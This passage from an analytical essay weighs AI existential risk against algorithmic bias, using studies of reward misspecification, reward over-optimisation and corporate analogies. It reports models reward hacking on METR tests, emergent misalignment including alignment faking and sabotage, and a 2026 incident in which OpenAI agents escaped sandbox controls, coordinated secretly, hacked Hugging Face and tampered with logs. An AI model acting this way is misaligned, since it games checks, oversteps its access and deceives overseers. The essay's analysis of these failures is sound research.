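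There is some evidence of this kind of repair. Austria's data protection authority stopped the jobseeker scores, and the American transplant network corrected Black patients' waiting times. But in each case, an institution that still worked was responding to a single faulty procedure. We can't infer from these cases what would happen if courts, regulators and newspapers were failing together.

Jedlička's criticism also applies better to Kasirzadeh than to Kulveit and colleagues. In Kasirzadeh's account, citizens' resistance to surveillance mainly leads to more surveillance. Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance and argue, perhaps wrongly, that it would fail because companies would use their new wealth to influence voters and governments, and because any country that held back would lose ground to the others.

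Jedlička does not find resistance entirely reassuring either. He thinks that the expectation of very powerful AI could cause a sudden social upheaval before anyone had built it, just as customers who believe a bank is about to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. He calls this upheaval a "social singularity". It could stop a slide towards disempowerment, or it could be the shock that makes everything collapse.

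### Permanent, or only worse

An existential catastrophe has to be permanent, and Kasirzadeh considers the objection that humanity has recovered from past collapses of civilisations. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, so a collapse in one place could spread everywhere, as the disruption from COVID-19 did.

This is a good reason to expect a wide collapse, but not a lasting one. COVID-19 reached almost every country, and they recovered from most of the disruption. A worldwide collapse would be harder to recover from than a local one, since nobody outside it could help. Still, the survivors would have libraries, tools and centuries to rebuild. Kasirzadeh leaves setting the critical threshold for later work. In the invented example, the society never recovered because the formula allows no repairs at 100 points, and her scenario similarly assumes that the collapse is permanent.

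Kulveit and colleagues have a better argument. Governments have enslaved and murdered people on an enormous scale, but they always needed some people to work and fight for them. That limited how badly they could treat everyone, and regimes that couldn't meet basic needs eventually fell. If machines did all the work and fighting, a regime could neglect people forever without weakening itself, and those people couldn't put pressure on it by refusing to work.

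However, this argument depends on AI that can replace people in almost every job, including in the police and the army. That is advanced AI by any reasonable definition, even if it never deliberately acts against people. So the version of the view with the best case for permanent damage isn't mainly about today's scoring systems, and the versions that are about present harms have trouble showing that the damage would be permanent. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen avoid this problem because the permanent damage in their account comes from nuclear war or a pandemic, but this leaves it unclear how much AI contributes.

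Whether the result is an existential catastrophe also depends on what counts as a loss. Relative disempowerment might leave people healthy, rich and well entertained. Kulveit and colleagues still count it as an enormous loss of potential, because humanity could no longer choose what to do with its resources. Someone who cares mainly about how well people live might call it a disappointing future rather than a catastrophe.

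Reducing one kind of harm can even increase the other. Replacing the hospital score's cost target with a measure of illness made the score fairer, but it would also have given hospitals a better reason to let software choose their patients. If the danger is that institutions stop needing human judgement, a biased score that caseworkers often overrule may be less of a threat than an excellent one that nobody questions.

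## Does a wrong objective do more damage as systems become more capable?

If biased scores and extinction by AI have the same cause, a given mistake in the objective should do more harm as the system pursuing it becomes more capable. Russell's argument depends on this.

Greater capability could also plausibly reduce the damage from a wrong objective. A more capable system might understand what people meant and do that instead, or help them write a better objective.

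### A proxy that leaves things out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved that under certain conditions an incomplete objective always ends badly. They describe the world by a number of attributes that people care about, and a robot whose objective mentions only some of them. The proof makes these assumptions:

- People always prefer more of any attribute, but the attributes compete for limited resources.
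- The robot's objective rises with each attribute it mentions and ignores the rest.
- The robot keeps going until it can't improve its score any further, or improves it without limit.
- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad for people. (Formally, the set of feasible states with utility of at least *u* is compact for every *u*.) Diminishing returns can have this effect, because each extra unit of an attribute is then worth less than the last.

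If even one attribute omitted from the robot's objective can fall far enough, the robot will eventually push people below any given level of utility, however low. It will keep moving resources from omitted attributes to those the objective includes for as long as it can.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the example of a social media feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is their sum, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The objective mentions only revenue and engagement. Suppose that the feed starts with plenty of diversity and well-being, and that no attribute can fall below zero:

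| | Revenue and engagement | Diversity and well-being | Score on the objective | Real utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 each | 7 each | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 each | 5 each | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 each | 0 each | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the robot helps people a lot, and anyone who checked on it partway would think the objective was fine. The final loss is small only because of the floor at zero. The theorem guarantees a disaster only if something the objective omits can get disastrously bad.

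### Ways out of the theorem

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show how to avoid this result. If the robot leaves every omitted attribute as it found it, any gain on a suitably chosen objective is a real gain. But this is hard to arrange without a complete list of those attributes.

Alternatively, people can keep revising the objective so that it always includes whatever matters most at the time. In the example, they would stop the robot when all four attributes reached 5. This works only if the robot doesn't waste resources, change the world faster than people can react, or interfere with the revisions. If it might waste resources without limit, the safest policy is to switch it off immediately.

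People can usually use at least the second way out with decision algorithms such as the hospital score, but an advanced agent might act too fast for them to use it, or might resist. The theorem therefore gives some support to both of the first two positions, because the flaw in the objective can be the same in both cases but the outcome depends on whether people can still correct it.

The theorem does not specify how capable a system must be before the decline begins. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) come closer to answering this question in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They consider objectives that reward outcomes, however the system achieves them, and measure how much information such an objective contains about what people want. Under their conditions, a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of this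 information.

Random or simple behaviour is safe under the same conditions. Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. If it acted at random, it would struggle to get any of its code accepted, so only a competent agent could do serious damage. They also find that limiting the agent's capability by the right amount makes it useful as well as safe. However, their agent always finds the best plan for its objective, which no real system does.

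### Over-optimisation curves

The classic experiments on this question, reported in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), used GPT-3 models, which are primitive by today's standards. The researchers studied reward models, which developers train to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Because collecting enough human opinions would have been expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They trained other reward models, called proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to imitate its choices.

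In best-of-*n* selection, a language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. A larger *n* means more optimisation pressure. Gao and colleagues measured how far this moves the chosen answers away from what the model would normally write, using a quantity called the KL divergence:

KL = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

Let *d* be the square root of the divergence. The true score followed the curve

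*R* = *d*(*a* − *b* × *d*)

where *a* reflects how much selection helps at first and *b* how quickly it starts to backfire. If *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.1, the true score peaks at 2.5 when *d* is 5, and falls back to zero when *d* is 10. Past that point, it would be better to take the first answer the model wrote.

Those values of *a* and *b* are only for illustration. Reaching a *d* of 5 would take about 200 billion answers, whereas the experiments stopped at 60,000, where *d* is about 3.2. But the researchers chose the curve's form after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

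Selecting harder on an inaccurate proxy can still improve results. Suppose a proxy's score is the true score plus random noise, and that the true score and the noise are both normally distributed around zero with the same variance. Answers with a proxy score of 6 then have an average true score of 3, and those with a proxy score of 10 have an average true score of 5. The true score rises only half as much as the proxy score, but it does rise. The decline in the experiments must therefore have come from something worse than ordinary noise, such as errors that get larger at the extremes.

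Size mattered in a surprising way. A language model with 6 billion parameters did not over-optimise more than one with 1.2 billion. The true score peaked at nearly the same divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and truth was almost the same. Larger proxies and more training data, meanwhile, led to better true scores. In these experiments, the damage came from selecting too hard with a poor proxy, and making the system that wrote the answers more capable did not add to it. (Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes of language model, so this is weak evidence about much larger ones.)

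Reinforcement learning, which gradually changes a model's behaviour to earn more reward, produced a similar curve, *d*(*a* − *b* × log *d*). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that this formula also fits training methods that don't use a separate reward model.

Developers could respond by collecting more data to improve the proxy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much this helps. They trained proxies on up to 300,000 comparisons from a reward model with 70 billion parameters, and found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

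√min(log *M*, *K*)

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the divergence that developers allow. Allowing more divergence helps only until *K* reaches about log *M*, and beyond that developers risk over-optimising. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles this limit, but raises the achievable gain by only about 40%. So it is possible to make an objective that withstands more pressure, but the data have to grow much faster than the pressure does.

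### Sudden changes in behaviour

More capability can also lead a system to do something completely different. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents of different sizes in four simulations: road traffic, the response to COVID-19, control of a patient's blood glucose, and the Atari game Riverraid. For five of the nine flawed objectives they tried, more capable agents did worse on the true objective, and for four of those five the drop was sudden.

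In one traffic simulation, the true objective was to keep journey times short, but the agent was rewarded for a high average speed. Smaller agents learned to steer a car onto a busy motorway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger agents kept the car stopped on the slip road. This raised the average speed, because most of the cars were already on the motorway, but the stopped car never finished its journey. Someone who had watched only the smaller agents would have had little reason to expect the larger ones to do this.

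The researchers chose the flawed objectives themselves, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often real objectives fail. Some flaws were harmless. In Riverraid, the true objective was the game's score, but one flawed objective rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Better agents survived longer and usually scored more.

Whether the larger agent did worse in the COVID-19 case also depends on a value judgement. It imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues counted this as worse because their true objective included the political damage from restricting people before they could see the danger. Someone who cared less about that damage might prefer the larger agent.

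### Models that know they are cheating

Unlike the agents in those simulations, language models can often identify what people want, but they have still cheated. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (METR, 2025) describes tests of o3, an OpenAI model, on programming and AI research tasks. In one, o3 had to write a fast program. Instead, it found the correct answer the scoring system had already calculated, returned it, and disabled part of the timing.

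METR found cheating in 0.7% of runs on a broad set of software tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on a set of AI research tasks, and o3 eventually cheated in every run of one of them. The rate may have been higher on the research tasks because o3 could see all of their scoring code, or because the tasks were harder.

METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan for the fast program followed the user's intentions, and it answered "no" every time. METR also tested whether different prompts would stop o3 from cheating on one task, running each prompt 20 times. According to some of the figures, reproduced in MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), o3 planned to cheat in 80% of runs with the original prompt and in 95% when the prompt told it to use only methods the designer probably intended. With so few runs, the increase could easily be chance. When the prompt presented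 the task as research with real consequences, o3 still cheated in 70% of runs, though METR acknowledges that o3 could probably tell this was artificial.

o3 got no reward for its scores on these tests. METR thinks it had learned to cheat during training, where cheating did earn reward. If so, the problem was in the objective that the developers used for training, and the clear instructions that o3 received later didn't correct it. People who tried the same tasks had a financial incentive to score well, but METR knew of only one who had cheated in a similar way.

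METR called the cheating relatively benign, because o3 explained what it was doing and its programs usually failed in obvious ways. METR was concerned that developers might train models not to get caught. If developers penalise only the cheating they detect, a model can earn reward by hiding its cheating better.

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a much more capable OpenAI model, and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. This made it hard to measure what the model could do. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that the model completes half the time. The result depended on how METR treated the cheating:

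| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these figures reliable. Cheating had become common enough to interfere with the tests people use to judge how dangerous a model is.

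The high rate doesn't prove that capability causes cheating, since METR thinks that the wording of the tasks and prompts also affects it. METR even found the result partly reassuring, because the misbehaviour was easy to see and OpenAI had reported other incidents itself. It would worry more about a future model that seemed much better behaved, which might have learned to avoid detection. In some of the incidents that OpenAI reported, the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. (OpenAI reviewed METR's post before publication, although METR says that this didn't change its conclusions.)

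### From cheating to other misbehaviour

*Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, a study Anthropic published in November 2025, suggests that a model that learns one kind of misbehaviour can develop others, though cheating on a programming test is a long way from trying to disempower humanity. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on coding tasks from the company's real training programme where cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat and also started to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded, including pretending to be aligned and attempting sabotage.

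*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports a later test in which models that learned to cheat during training showed a clear rise in other misbehaviour, while models that never learned to cheat did not. The researchers also tried inoculation prompting, where the model is told during training that cheating is acceptable in that setting. Models that learned to cheat under those instructions scored about as well on tests for wider misbehaviour as models that had never cheated.

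They also trained a model on documents that described cheating as compatible with good behaviour. The model adopted this belief and defended it in debates and under hostile questioning, but the belief did not prevent the wider misbehaviour.

A flawed objective can do more damage in a capable system than in a simple one if its effects spread to other tasks. COMPAS may predict re-arrest badly, but it does nothing else, so the flaw can't spread. A language model that learns to cheat in coding exercises might also cheat when it is later used to run a company's accounts.

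It also shows that the objective is only part of the cause. Cheating earned reward with or without the inoculation prompts, yet the prompts made a large difference to how the model behaved in other situations. It is too early to call the prompts a solution, because *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common interventions can hide the wider misbehaviour until something in the context triggers it.

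### Steady pursuit or a hot mess

A capable system might fail because it steadily pursues the wrong goal, or because it is erratic and pursues no goal for long. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to find out which is more common. They gave models the same question at least 30 times and divided the errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is consistent error, such as always choosing the same wrong answer. Variance is inconsistent error, such as choosing a different answer each time. The researchers define incoherence as variance divided by total error.

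Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and a family of Qwen3 models on exam questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors were, even across attempts at the same question. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions but not on the hardest ones, where they may have been less coherent, though the trend was noisy. The researchers therefore expect failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

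If they are right, this weakens the argument about power-seeking agents, because such agents need to stick to a plan. But incoherence is the share of error that is inconsistent, so it can rise even when consistent and inconsistent error both fall. For example, if a small model has 20 points of consistent error and 20 of inconsistent error, and a large model has 2 and 8, incoherence rises from 50% to 80% even though the large model makes less of both kinds of error.

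A more serious limitation is that the tasks had right answers, and Hägele and colleagues don't think the models' training rewarded the wrong thing to any meaningful extent. They say that if it had, error from the wrong objective might come to dominate as models improved, because other kinds of error would shrink towards zero. So they see their results as a reason to do more research on reward hacking. The study is better evidence against the perfect planner in Marklund and colleagues' theory than against the idea that wrong objectives become more dangerous.

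Their measure also compares separate attempts, so a model that cheats in half of its runs would look incoherent even if it cheated persistently in each of those runs. Combining attempts can cancel out erratic errors. When the researchers averaged the answers from several attempts, the variance fell in proportion to the number of attempts, while the bias stayed the same. They doubt that this would help much with real-world actions, many of which are irreversible. But agents that work together can also share information, as OpenAI discovered in July 2026.

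### The Hugging Face incident

That month, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with fewer safeguards than usual. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An internal research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol was mainly responsible.

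OpenAI let two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, study the agents' behaviour on its premises. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had been using an unauthorised message board to work together, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. In his summary, Greenblatt (2026) says the agents took less than four hours to develop a way of cheating that worked throughout the test. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring system into accepting it, and also tried to tamper with the logs.

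The agents first appeared to have broken into Hugging Face to find answers to the test. Fortune (2026) reported this in July, along with OpenAI's view that the agents had no malicious intent. A Hugging Face employee who helped investigate said that the agent he had studied "wasn't trying to break things". The METR report concluded that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the scoring system worked, rather than to steal the answers. On either account, the agents attacked a company that had nothing to do with the test in an attempt to score well.

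The objective was only one of at least three things that went wrong here. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that investigators should first check whether a failure came from how people specified the task, what the system learned, how it carried out the task, or a combination of these. In this case, the test rewarded a score that agents could try to obtain by cheating. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI found that the agents' habit of cheating had emerged in its research environment more than two months earlier, and concluded that alignment had failed as much as security. The barriers around the agents also failed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

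Fixing any one of these might have prevented the attack. But the damage also depended heavily on the agents' ability to hack. A model that couldn't hack would have had the same incentive to cheat, but it couldn't have attacked Hugging Face.

### How much the incident tells us about existential risk

For people who worry about power-seeking agents, the most important point is that a goal as trivial as improving their scores led the agents to seek internet access, form alliances and try to alter the record of what they had done. The theory of instrumental convergence predicts this behaviour, and the incident is much better evidence for the theory than simulated players locking away a ramp. The agents also kept at it for days, which is hard to describe as a "hot mess", though about 500 of them did not join the attack.

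On the other hand, the conditions were unusually favourable to an attack. The agents were being tested on hacking, so they had reason to think that breaking into systems was part of the task. OpenAI had also reduced the safeguards, and its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the system-level guardrails used in its products would have recognised the activity as unsafe. OpenAI has an obvious interest in saying so, but if it is true, existing precautions could have stopped the attack. Investigators also found little sign that the agents had any goal beyond a good score on the test, and that goal gives an agent no obvious reason to seek permanent control of the world.

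The outside investigation was also limited. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and Fortune reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July. They could learn a lot about the attack in that time, but much less about how training had produced agents that would carry it out.

One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot" and said it might be the last. The first claim seems right, because the incident is strong evidence that a capable system can respond to a badly scored task by deliberately harming outsiders, which no scoring formula could do. It is much weaker evidence that people would permanently lose control, because the agents never had to overcome a determined effort to stop them.

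Whether there will be more warnings depends partly on what OpenAI and other developers do next. Carlsmith hoped that people would learn from smaller failures before a catastrophic one, and this incident was a very good chance to learn because it was serious, public and survivable. But OpenAI had not acted in time on earlier signs. If developers now train their models until the visible cheating stops, they will also need a way to tell whether the models have stopped cheating or just hide it better.

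## Does treating alignment as a problem of all decision algorithms weaken the case for existential concern?

If decision algorithms include procedures that people carry out, then aligning an AI system is one case of a much older problem, which is how to delegate a decision and still get what you wanted. A company that tells its managers to raise the share price and a ministry that judges hospitals by the length of their waiting lists have both replaced what people want with a measurable target, without writing any software.

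Companies and governments have pursued the wrong goals for centuries and humanity is still here, so some people conclude that perhaps it can survive misaligned AI too. Others conclude that there is little reason to expect an easy solution for AI, because nobody has found a general way to stop companies and governments from pursuing the wrong goals.

### Companies as "slow AIs"

Nick Bostrom imagined an AI that runs a factory, has orders to make as many paperclips as possible, and ends up taking the whole world's resources. In *The Alignment Problem Is Not New*, the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly (2023) argues that people have already built machines like this in the form of corporations, which he calls "slow AIs", a description he borrows from the science fiction writer Charlie Stross. He says their overriding command is to increase profits and shareholder value. His examples include fossil-fuel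 companies that deny climate change and Purdue Pharma, which marketed the opioid OxyContin as non-addictive and successfully lobbied regulators to limit their planned warnings to doctors.

A company's human executives and board members are supposed to restrain it. O'Reilly thinks they often fail because the company pays them in stock options, which gives them the same objective as the company.

According to Boing Boing (2017), Stross also said in a speech in Leipzig that technology billionaires who fear runaway AI are projecting their fear of their own businesses onto computers. He may be right about the billionaires, but that would not make their fear of AI unjustified.

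O'Reilly's examples are also some of the worst things that companies have done. The pursuit of profit leads other companies to make vaccines and grow food. The Purdue case shows that a company can do enormous harm when profit conflicts with human welfare, and that it may fight anyone who tries to correct it. We would need a much broader survey to find out how often that conflict occurs.

### Whose goals the system serves

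*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) treats companies, governments and AI systems as examples of the principal-agent problem from economics, in which a principal delegates a task to an agent. Delegation can fail because the principal misjudges what she wants, because she conveys it badly, or because the agent doesn't carry it out as she intended. The agent also needs some freedom, since delegating is of little use if the agent has to ask about everything, but that freedom lets a misaligned agent do harm.

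Economists usually assume that a worker already has his own goals, and study which incentives will get him to do the job anyway. AI developers want to know how to give a system the right goals. Korinek and Balwit think these questions are more similar than they seem, because parents and managers try to shape what people want, while programmers often have to work around parts of a system they can't rewrite.

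They distinguish two kinds of alignment:

- *Direct alignment* means that a system pursues the goals of whoever operates it.
- *Social alignment* means that it pursues the goals of society, taking into account everyone it affects.

In one of their examples, Ted wants his software for screening job applicants to be free of racial bias, so he leaves race out of the data. The software uses names and addresses instead, and its decisions are still biased. This is a failure of direct alignment, because the software does something Ted didn't want. In another example, Mark builds a system that maximises engagement on a social network, and he keeps running it after learning that it is making politics more polarised. This is a failure of social alignment, because the system does what Mark wants at other people's expense. Purdue's behaviour looks much more like Mark's than Ted's.

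Social alignment has a further difficulty, which is that society may not have consistent goals. Suppose three officials have to rank three groups for help from an employment office:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official 1 | Young people | Long-term unemployed | Returning parents |
| Official 2 | Long-term unemployed | Returning parents | Young people |
| Official 3 | Returning parents | Young people | Long-term unemployed |

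Two of the three prefer young people to the long-term unemployed, two prefer the long-term unemployed to returning parents, and two prefer returning parents to young people. Whichever group the office chooses, a majority would have preferred another. The Marquis de Condorcet noticed this in the eighteenth century, and Kenneth Arrow later proved that, under some reasonable-looking conditions, every method of combining people's preferences has problems of this kind unless one person decides everything. Korinek and Balwit conclude that AI systems should at least respect the choices society broadly agrees on, and that politics has to settle as much of the rest as it can.

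Almost everyone agrees on the goal of avoiding human extinction, which is true of few other goals. Whose values count therefore matters much more for a benefit score than for extinction, since an AI system that killed everyone would also have failed its operator. But countries that agree on this goal may still take risks for fear of losing an AI race.

### An argument that would also condemn corporations

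Katja Grace (2022) makes the case for reassurance in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. She sets out the usual argument for existential risk in three steps, then restates it with corporations in place of AI. She thinks the argument proves too much, because the same reasoning implies that corporations will probably ruin the future, which she considers false.

| Step | Advanced AI | Corporations |
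|---|---|---|
| It will have goals | Systems that pursue goals are more useful, and training may produce them by accident | Companies that pursue goals are more profitable |
| The goals will be bad | Goals that look useful can turn out to be disastrous, and nobody knows how to give a system a particular goal | Maximising revenue can look useful until a company has enough power to harm society openly, and nobody knows how to give it a better goal |
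| It will take control | Greater intelligence lets it win quickly or accumulate power gradually | A company can do far more than any individual, so it should accumulate power too |

A few details don't carry over, such as the claim about training, but Grace doesn't think the argument depends on them. She accepts that corporations seek power and that their goals differ from humanity's. This causes real problems, but people have mostly kept them under control, and many are glad that corporations exist. She suggests that a world with advanced AI might be similar.

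One could reply that corporations consist of people, who can restrain them, and that they may not be intelligent or consistent enough to take over the world. Grace anticipates these replies and answers that the original argument then needs to mention these differences. For instance, if corporations are safe because they consist of people, then AI must be dangerous partly because it doesn't.

She is right about that. Being goal-directed and misaligned can't be enough to make something an existential threat, or we would have to count corporations as one. This is a bigger problem for anyone who says companies are already a kind of runaway AI than for Carlsmith, whose premises include separate estimates of whether AI systems would gain power on a huge scale and whether people could take it back.

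It is harder to say which step fails for corporations. The second may fail because their goals overlap with ours enough to be tolerable. That would be encouraging, since AI systems that learn from human examples might also end up with tolerable goals. Or perhaps only the third fails, and corporations would be very dangerous if they could overpower everyone else. No corporation has ever had that much power, so we can't infer from humanity's survival which explanation is right, or whether corporate goals would be safe in something more powerful.

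### Poor optimisers made of people

Many people who worry about AI think corporations are a bad comparison. A company employs a small part of humanity and has no clear way to become more powerful than the rest of humanity. As it grows, it has to spend more effort coordinating its employees, some of whom care more about their own careers than about the company's goals.

Bostrom distinguishes three kinds of superintelligence: one that thinks faster than people, one that thinks better, and one that consists of many minds working together. AISafety.info says that corporations come closest to the last kind, but only in a limited sense, because Bostrom reserves the term for something much more powerful than any existing human group. A company can have thousands of people write a large program in parallel, but if a problem needs one very deep insight, it can't do much better than its cleverest employee.

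A contributor to the online discussion *What is the relevance of profit per employee to the question of the power of organizations?* objected that companies suffer from diminishing returns and often fail, so they are either not very good at maximising profit or not trying to. Either way, the contributor argued, they don't look much like the AI people are afraid of. Another contributor replied that the important comparison is with the most successful companies, which have thousands of employees and seem to be very good at making money.

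Companies can be good at reaching narrow goals. Suppose a broadband provider keeps any change to its telephone menu that reduces cancellations and drops any that doesn't. After a few years, customers who want to leave get lost in the menu, although no manager decided to trap them. AI training also works by keeping what scores well. But a company can't discover how to take over the world this way, because it would have to try out parts of the plan and see which worked. The agents that Carlsmith and MIRI fear could work out the plan in advance.

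If corporations are such poor optimisers, we can infer little about AI from their record, in either direction. Someone who dismisses the comparison when Grace uses it to reassure people can't rely on it when O'Reilly uses it to alarm them.

Grace also argues, without relying on the comparison between companies and AI, that people overestimate how much power comes from an individual's intelligence. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the world because he can use what earlier people discovered. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann among them. An AI system would similarly need money, allies, legal rights and trust, which people might refuse to give it. Its owners would probably keep whatever it earned.

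This is a good reason to doubt that a system slightly more intelligent than a person could take over. It is a weaker reason to doubt that many such systems could do so together, and Grace says that AI systems would probably be better than people at absorbing information and coordinating. Developers will also have reasons to keep building more capable systems after the first slightly superhuman one. People's defences should also improve, perhaps with the help of other AI systems, so a lot depends on whether those systems would side with people or with each other. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents cooperated on an attack that nobody had authorised, which is a bad sign, but they were not guarding against one another.

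### What governments have done

The most powerful human organisations are governments, not companies. Governments have murdered people on a scale that no modern company has approached, and a few could kill a large part of humanity with nuclear weapons. Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords* argues that governments are more dangerous than corporations because they write their own laws and compete by means such as taxation, subterfuge and war.

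Companies have been fairly safe partly because governments supervise them. No government would let a large company build its own nuclear arsenal, and courts can fine a company or break it up. The strongest governments have nothing more powerful supervising them, and a superintelligent AI might not either. If so, governments are a better comparison than companies, at least for judging what happens when nobody can overrule an organisation with bad goals.

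No government has ever ruled everyone, and even terrible ones come to an end. Rival governments stopped many of them, and others fell when their own soldiers and officials stopped obeying. But it isn't clear that AI systems would have rivals strong enough to stop them, or would need anyone's obedience.

The record also weakens the idea that misaligned goals are usually tolerable. Some governments have had almost complete power over the people they ruled, and the results were often horrific. Others have used great power fairly well, which suggests that elections, courts and a free press can do a lot to prevent abuse. These institutions took centuries to develop and still fail regularly. After listing some recent failures of social alignment, Korinek and Balwit ask how society can hope to cope with much more powerful systems if it struggles with the ones it has.

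We shouldn't infer from the long history of failure that aligning AI is impossible. Developers can inspect an AI system's internal workings, test it thousands of times and retrain it, while people who design institutions can't do this to the officials who run them. The history is better evidence about social alignment, which requires people to agree, than about the technical work of getting a system to follow its operator's instructions.

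### The decision to hand over control

If alignment is a problem of delegated decisions, people could also avoid it by delegating less. Jessica Dai makes this argument in her 2023 *Gradient* essay, *The Artificiality of Alignment*. She thinks the warning that AI might kill everyone if it becomes too powerful leaves out several conditions. People would first have to let algorithms make important decisions about policy, business or individual lives, and give them direct access to resources such as power grids.

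Dai worries that if people hear that AI may soon be powerful enough to destroy humanity, they may conclude that it is also good enough to run things. She points out that researchers have spent years studying whether particular algorithms improve particular decisions, and that people who dismiss these studies as merely local are ignoring useful lessons. For example, an algorithm might reduce the number of people in jail without reducing racial disparities among them. A court that knew this would have to decide what it wanted before handing the decision to the algorithm.

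Several readers of Reboot, where the essay first appeared, objected that a dangerous AI might take power without being given it, even while working on a small task, because doing so would help. Dai replied that she had always struggled to imagine how this would happen, and asked whether someone would still need to have given the system instructions at some point. One of the readers went back to the literature and partly agreed with her. In many scenarios people do give AI systems power first, but the instructions are well-intentioned and the harm comes from goals the developers never intended.

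The readers' objection has become much stronger since then, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face took access that nobody had granted. Dai could fairly answer that OpenAI chose to build agents that were good at hacking and then to reduce their safeguards. But the rest of society had no say in those decisions.

A Reboot reader raised another objection, asking who "we" are when Dai says that we would have to decide to abdicate responsibility. Humanity doesn't make collective decisions about AI, and competition pushes each company to automate, as Kulveit and colleagues also argue. To keep people in charge, something would have to hold back every organisation at once. The reader thought this would take preparation and regulation, and that people won't prepare unless someone talks about advanced AI before it arrives.

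The disagreement is therefore partly about whether people keep control by default. If they do, and lose it only by choosing to give it up, warnings about superintelligence may do more harm than good. But the warnings are necessary if competition takes control away from people unless they act together. This second case seems more realistic for companies in a competitive market. A monopoly such as a court or a benefits office has much more freedom to refuse to give up control, which is why Dai's advice is most useful for the decision algorithms that governments already run.

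### What the comparison changes, in numbers

Breaking the existential risk from a system into three factors makes it easier to see what the comparison with human organisations changes:

risk = P(misaligned) × P(could overpower correction) × P(correction fails)

The first factor is the chance that the system's goals differ seriously from what people want. The second is the chance that a misaligned system could reach a position where nobody could stop it. The third is the chance that people fail to stop such a system before it gets there.

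All the numbers below are invented, and only the way they change matters.

| | Misaligned | Could overpower correction | Correction fails | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A large company | 95% | 0.1% | 20% | 0.02% |
| Advanced AI, before the comparison | 40% | 20% | 50% | 4% |
| Advanced AI, if it is nothing like an organisation | 60% | 20% | 50% | 6% |
| Advanced AI, if it is somewhat like one | 60% | 20% | 30% | 3.6% |
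| Advanced AI, if it is very like one | 60% | 20% | 10% | 1.2% |

The first row resolves Grace's puzzle about corporations. A company that almost certainly has the wrong goals can still pose very little existential risk, because it has almost no chance of overpowering everyone. Making it more misaligned would hardly increase that risk.

The comparison should make us more pessimistic about the first factor, the chance of misalignment, because people have found it so hard to give organisations the right goals. In the table, that chance rises from 40% to 60%. Raising it to the company's 95% would be a mistake, because most corporate misalignment is fairly mild. Grace notes that people's values differ too, and that some divergence between an AI system's values and ours would probably be fine.

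The second factor hardly changes, because it depends on what advanced AI will be able to do, and a pharmaceutical company's misconduct is no evidence about that. Grace's point about money, allies and trust could lower it a little, as could Dai's advice if people followed it. But both arguments concern AI directly and would be just as strong without the comparison to a company.

Whether the comparison is reassuring then depends on the third factor, the chance that correction fails. With a 60% chance of misalignment, the overall risk falls below the original 4% only if this third factor drops below about 33%. People have corrected organisations many times, but this is relevant to AI only if AI resembles organisations in the ways that made correction possible.

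Speed is one of them. O'Reilly points out that bank regulators reacted too slowly to mortgage-backed derivatives before the financial crisis, even though those markets took years to grow. An AI agent can carry out a long series of actions in an afternoon. Even a regulator that oversees companies well might not notice until the agent had finished.

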